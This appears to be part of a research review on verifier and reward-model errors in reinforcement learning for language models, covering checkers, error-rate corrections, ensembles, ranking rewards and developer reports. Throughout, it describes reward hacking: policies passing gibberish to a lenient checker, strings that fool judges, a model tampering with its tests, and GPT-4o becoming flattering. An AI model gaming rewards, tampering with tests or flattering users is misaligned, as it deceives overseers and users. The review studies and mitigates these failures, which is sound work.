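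Rechecking helped more on questions whose answers can be written in more ways. On general science questions, the rule-based checker recognised only 47% of right answers, and the second checker added 3.6 points. Rechecking may also matter more for stronger policies. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers missed more of the right answers from stronger models.

Tan and colleagues found that doubling the size of a 7-billion-parameter policy, which roughly doubles the compute per step, lowered its error rate by 11 to 12 points. In a rough comparison, the second checker gave slightly less improvement per unit of extra compute than a larger policy did, while TinyV gave about four times as much as the larger policy, on a choice of questions that favoured TinyV. The tests were different, so only large differences in these gains mean much.

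### Why a more accurate checker may add little

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of verifiers on about 43,000 labelled answers from many language models. On their test set, the 3-billion-parameter version judged 97% of answers correctly, compared with 66% for Math-Verify, a popular rule-based checker. This comparison overstates xVerify's advantage, because the test includes multiple-choice and text-classification questions, which Math-Verify was not intended to check. On mathematics alone, xVerify scored 96% and Math-Verify 87%. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a reward for RL.

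One reason for the small gains may be that rule-based checkers are already good enough on ordinary mathematics. The checkers that Huang and colleagues tested accepted 86% of right answers on average and almost no wrong ones, which gives a Youden index J of about 0.86. If the errors were random, a perfect checker would shorten training by only about 14%. The policy can also adapt to a strict checker. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to write their answers in the notation Math-Verify accepts, which leaves little for a more tolerant checker to correct.

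Making a checker more accurate can also introduce a new weakness. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their second checker to recognise more right answers. Among answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, the fine-tuned checker recognised 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. Yet the policy trained with it peaked at 55.6%, barely better than with the rule-based checker alone. After about 450 steps, the policy's reward jumped, while the quality of its answers, as judged by GPT-4o, eventually fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single bracket or gibberish, which the fine-tuned checker accepted.

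Huang and colleagues then tested a range of checkers with 13 kinds of fake answer. The fine-tuned checker accepted empty symbols 30% of the time. The original version accepted them 24% of the time, yet the policy had not exploited it. The researchers suspect their policy was too weak to find the loophole.

A 3-billion-parameter xVerify model, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of fake answer. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% when trained with the rule-based checker and 20.4% with the original second checker. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the 1.3-point lead over the original second checker means little, but xVerify's resistance to exploitation is a clear advantage that an ordinary accuracy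 test would have missed.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs can correct the training update and leave the verifier as it is. Take the earlier example of random errors with a false positive rate (FPR) of 20% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 30%, so that J is 0.5. The *backward* correction replaces each reward r with

(r − FPR) / J

An accepted answer then scores 1.6 and a rejected one scores −0.4. Right answers average 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

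The averages are correct for any positive J, but individual rewards get noisier as J shrinks. If the error rates are 40% and 50%, J is 0.1, and the two possible scores are 6 and −4. A right answer's score still averages 1, but with a standard deviation of 5. The number of answers needed to average out the noise grows in proportion to 1/J², and dividing by a small J also magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates.

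The *forward* correction avoids this division. In a simple form, it gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − FNR), which are 0.3 and −0.7 in the first example. Right answers have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −0.5, or −J. The average update depends only on the difference between these two averages, so the policy still moves in the correct direction. No weight is larger than 1 in absolute value, and the developer needs to know only the false negative rate. However, the difference is still J, so the correction doesn't restore the strength of the signal.

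Neither formula adds information about a particular answer. Each one shifts or rescales the verifier's verdicts, and GRPO's normalisation would cancel that change, so developers apply the corrections after normalising. Random errors upset the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, and the backward correction restores it when the algorithm preserves the scale of the rewards.

Gupta and Joshi review the results of correcting for errors in the reward. Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small verifier. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. When the errors came from real verifiers, corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics by estimating the error rates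 of reward models from a small labelled set. These results are some of the better evidence for the advice to calibrate, since measuring how often a reward was wrong improved the policy without improving the reward model.

The corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. When Zhu and Kang used the policy's own frequent mistakes as reference answers, the forward correction failed even with the exact error rates. None of the studies in the review tested either correction against a loophole the policy could learn to exploit.

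### Closing loopholes

When a verifier's errors are exploitable, a developer can use a trusted verifier on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty verifier and a perfect one. With the perfect verifier at every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required it at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded.

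Another approach is to train a judge on answers that fool it. Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, this reduced the average number of wrongly accepted answers from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that such answers had caused across two datasets. A new search still found strings that fooled the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time, so a stronger policy might have found them too.

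A developer can also leave the verifier unchanged and penalise signs of cheating inside the policy. Wu and Tang found a pattern in a small model's internal activity that accompanied attempts to tamper with its tests. Reducing the advantage of answers with this pattern cut the cheating rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. The share of programming problems that the model solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, but most of its ability was still missing.

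Some repairs take very little work. In Zhang's study of weak test suites, checking 16 sample programs per task showed where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of these errors. But the policies had not exploited the weak tests, so this repair would probably have improved the reward without improving the policy.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

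When the reward is a learned model, developers can train several versions and distrust any output that the versions score differently. A *pessimistic* rule uses the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and another answer 0.4, 0.6, 3.8, 4.2 and 4.5. The second answer has the higher average, 2.7 against 2.0, but the lowest-score rule ranks the first higher, 1.9 against 0.4. The rule rejects some good outputs in order to avoid those that only some of the models score highly.

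Coste and colleagues tested both rules in 2023 with ensembles of five reward models. The rules almost eliminated over-optimisation under best-of-n sampling and reduced it under PPO. Adding a small KL penalty to PPO prevented it without the performance loss seen with a single reward model. Training and running five reward models takes more compute than using one.

Ensembles work less well when their members make the same mistakes. If any two of k models have errors with correlation c, averaging their scores reduces the noise as much as averaging

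k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent models would. With c = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the members share some errors. A low score from one member can't protect against an output that all of them overrate.

More recent work has found the same problem in language models used as judges. In a 2026 study that Gupta and Joshi review, nine leading judges counted as only about two independent votes. The formula then implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which a hundred judges would count as only 2.3 independent votes. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. In another study, a method that models the judges' shared biases beat majority voting on most tests and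 withstood two known tricks for fooling judges. Neither study used the combined judgements in RL.

### Rewards from rankings

A language model judge that compares two answers has to turn its verdict into a number before GRPO can use it. The usual reward is the probability that the judge assigns to the verdict "this answer is better". If the judge writes out its reasoning first, this probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has already determined the verdict. An answer that is slightly better than the alternative then earns almost the same reward as one that is far better.

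*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead bases each answer's reward on how many comparisons it wins. In one version, the judge compares the policy's answers with each other and counts how many others each one beats. In another, the judge compares each answer with a fixed set of *anchors*, which are answers from a reference model that doesn't change during training. Asking the judge eight times and taking the majority verdict makes each comparison more reliable.

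They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on open-ended requests. With a judge of the same size, its scores on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat quality, were:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- |
| None (before RL) | 27.4% |
| Ordinary reward model | 33.2% |
| Judge's probability | 35.8% |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3% |

Counting wins added 3.6 points, and voting added another 1.9. The choice of reward mattered about as much as the size of the judge. A policy trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge that compared its answers with each other, without voting, scored 36.4%, slightly more than the policy trained on the 8-billion-parameter judge's probabilities.

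Wang and colleagues say that counting wins works better partly because the judge's probabilities are poorly calibrated. The experiment does not isolate that cause, because counting wins also uses many more comparisons. The probability method compares each answer with only one reference, so one odd verdict can decide the reward. When the judge gave its probability without reasoning first, which should avoid the jump towards 0 or 1, the score was 35.1%, no better than before. This suggests that much of the gain comes from the extra comparisons.

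The comparisons require more judgements than the probability method, which needs only eight for eight answers to a prompt. Comparing every pair needs 28, and comparing each answer with eight anchors needs 64, or 512 with eight votes per comparison. Anchors therefore take less work than comparing every pair only when there are few of them relative to the number of answers. In tests with the smaller judge, performance levelled off or slightly declined with 256 anchors.

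### Reward models without human labels

Collecting human comparisons is one of the main costs of training a reward model. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, replaced them with ordinary web pages about mathematics. They split each passage in two and trained a reward model to score the true continuation above continuations from other passages. A batch of 32 passages yields 992 comparisons, because each beginning has one true continuation and 31 false ones. The training set had only 11 million tokens.

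They then used GRPO to train two Llama policies, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on each of two mathematics datasets. They compared their 7-billion-parameter reward model with two Skywork reward models, whose developers had used 26 million carefully selected preference pairs. They also included a control, the same 7-billion-parameter model before any reward training:

| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
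| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before RL) | 26.8% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 87.6% |
| Untrained control | 39.9% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 87.9% |
| Web text | 42.0% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 43.9% | 81.9% | 46.5% | 88.4% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 41.9% | 83.3% | 44.7% | 88.2% |

The smaller policy gained 15.2 points on MATH with the web-text reward model and 13.1 with the untrained control, so learning from web text accounts for only about 2 points of the gain. In the other three columns, it accounts for about 1 point. The control may have helped because even an untrained scoring layer uses a capable language model's representation of the text. Or the policy may have needed little information from the reward, as some Qwen models did in the experiments with random rewards.

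The curated preference pairs still had an advantage on MATH, where the smaller Skywork model trained the best policies. On GSM8K, the trained reward models differed by 1.4 points or less. Web text may be more useful as a first stage of training. When Fan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on existing preference datasets, its RewardBench 2 score rose by 6.5 points, or by 10.4 if they had first trained it on web text. An instruction-tuned model gained 13.1 points from the same datasets.

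They also tried to reduce overconfidence by penalizing the square of each score during reward training, which discourages extreme values. Without the penalty, best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K peaked at a small n and eventually fell below that of choosing at random. With it, accuracy rose and then levelled off, and the largest gain was about 5 points instead of 2.8. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so the penalty must have changed how the reward model ranked some answers. The result supports discouraging extreme scores during reward training, but it does not show that recalibrating a finished reward model would help.

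### What developers report from large runs

Developers of large models have seen reward errors at scales that few academic experiments reach. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason using only rule-based rewards. It avoided learned reward models because policies tend to exploit them in large-scale RL, and because retraining them takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek-R1 also had to be a helpful chatbot, so DeepSeek-AI used preference rewards, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final RL stage. It had found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

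In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering. According to the company, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

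Reports like these can establish that a problem occurred, because a single run is enough to see a score rise while quality falls. They are much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the user ratings. Measuring what DeepSeek-AI gained by delaying preference rewards would require a second, otherwise identical run that used them throughout.

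ByteDance published some of the missing comparisons in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained policies with about 25 and 150 billion parameters, combining three kinds of reward. Programs checked answers where possible, for example by running code. For other reasoning tasks, a judge compared the policy's answer with a known solution. For tasks such as creative writing, an ordinary reward model picked the best of several answers from the model before RL, and the judge compared the policy's answer with that one.

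The researchers first tried to improve the smaller policy by adding five million prompts to the original one million. The overall test score was 37.7 with or without the new prompts, and in the larger run it peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined. On about 90% of the new prompts, the judge preferred the policy's answers to the reference answers. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many exploited the judge and were worse than the references.

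So they kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, adjusting for differences between subjects. They also began training with programming and mathematics, where the reward was hardest to exploit. Together these changes raised the smaller policy's score from 37.7 to 38.8 and the larger one's from 49.7 to 50.8. In a separate human evaluation, the larger policy's score rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts worked less well.

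Shen and colleagues improved the policy without making the reward more accurate, by training on low-scoring prompts, where the reward was more trustworthy. These prompts are also harder, so part of the improvement may have come from their difficulty. Selecting the prompts took little extra compute, because they used the smaller policy to choose them and reused the selection for the larger one.

They also ranked the three kinds of reward by resistance to exploitation. On tasks checked by programs, test scores kept improving throughout training. On tasks graded by a judge, scores improved until about step 2,800 when the judge had a known solution and until about step 2,100 when it did not. But each reward graded different tasks, and scores may have stopped improving earlier on creative writing because it offers less room for improvement than programming. Separating the two explanations would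 require grading the same tasks with each kind of reward, for instance by training one policy on mathematics with an answer checker and another with a judge that never sees the solution.
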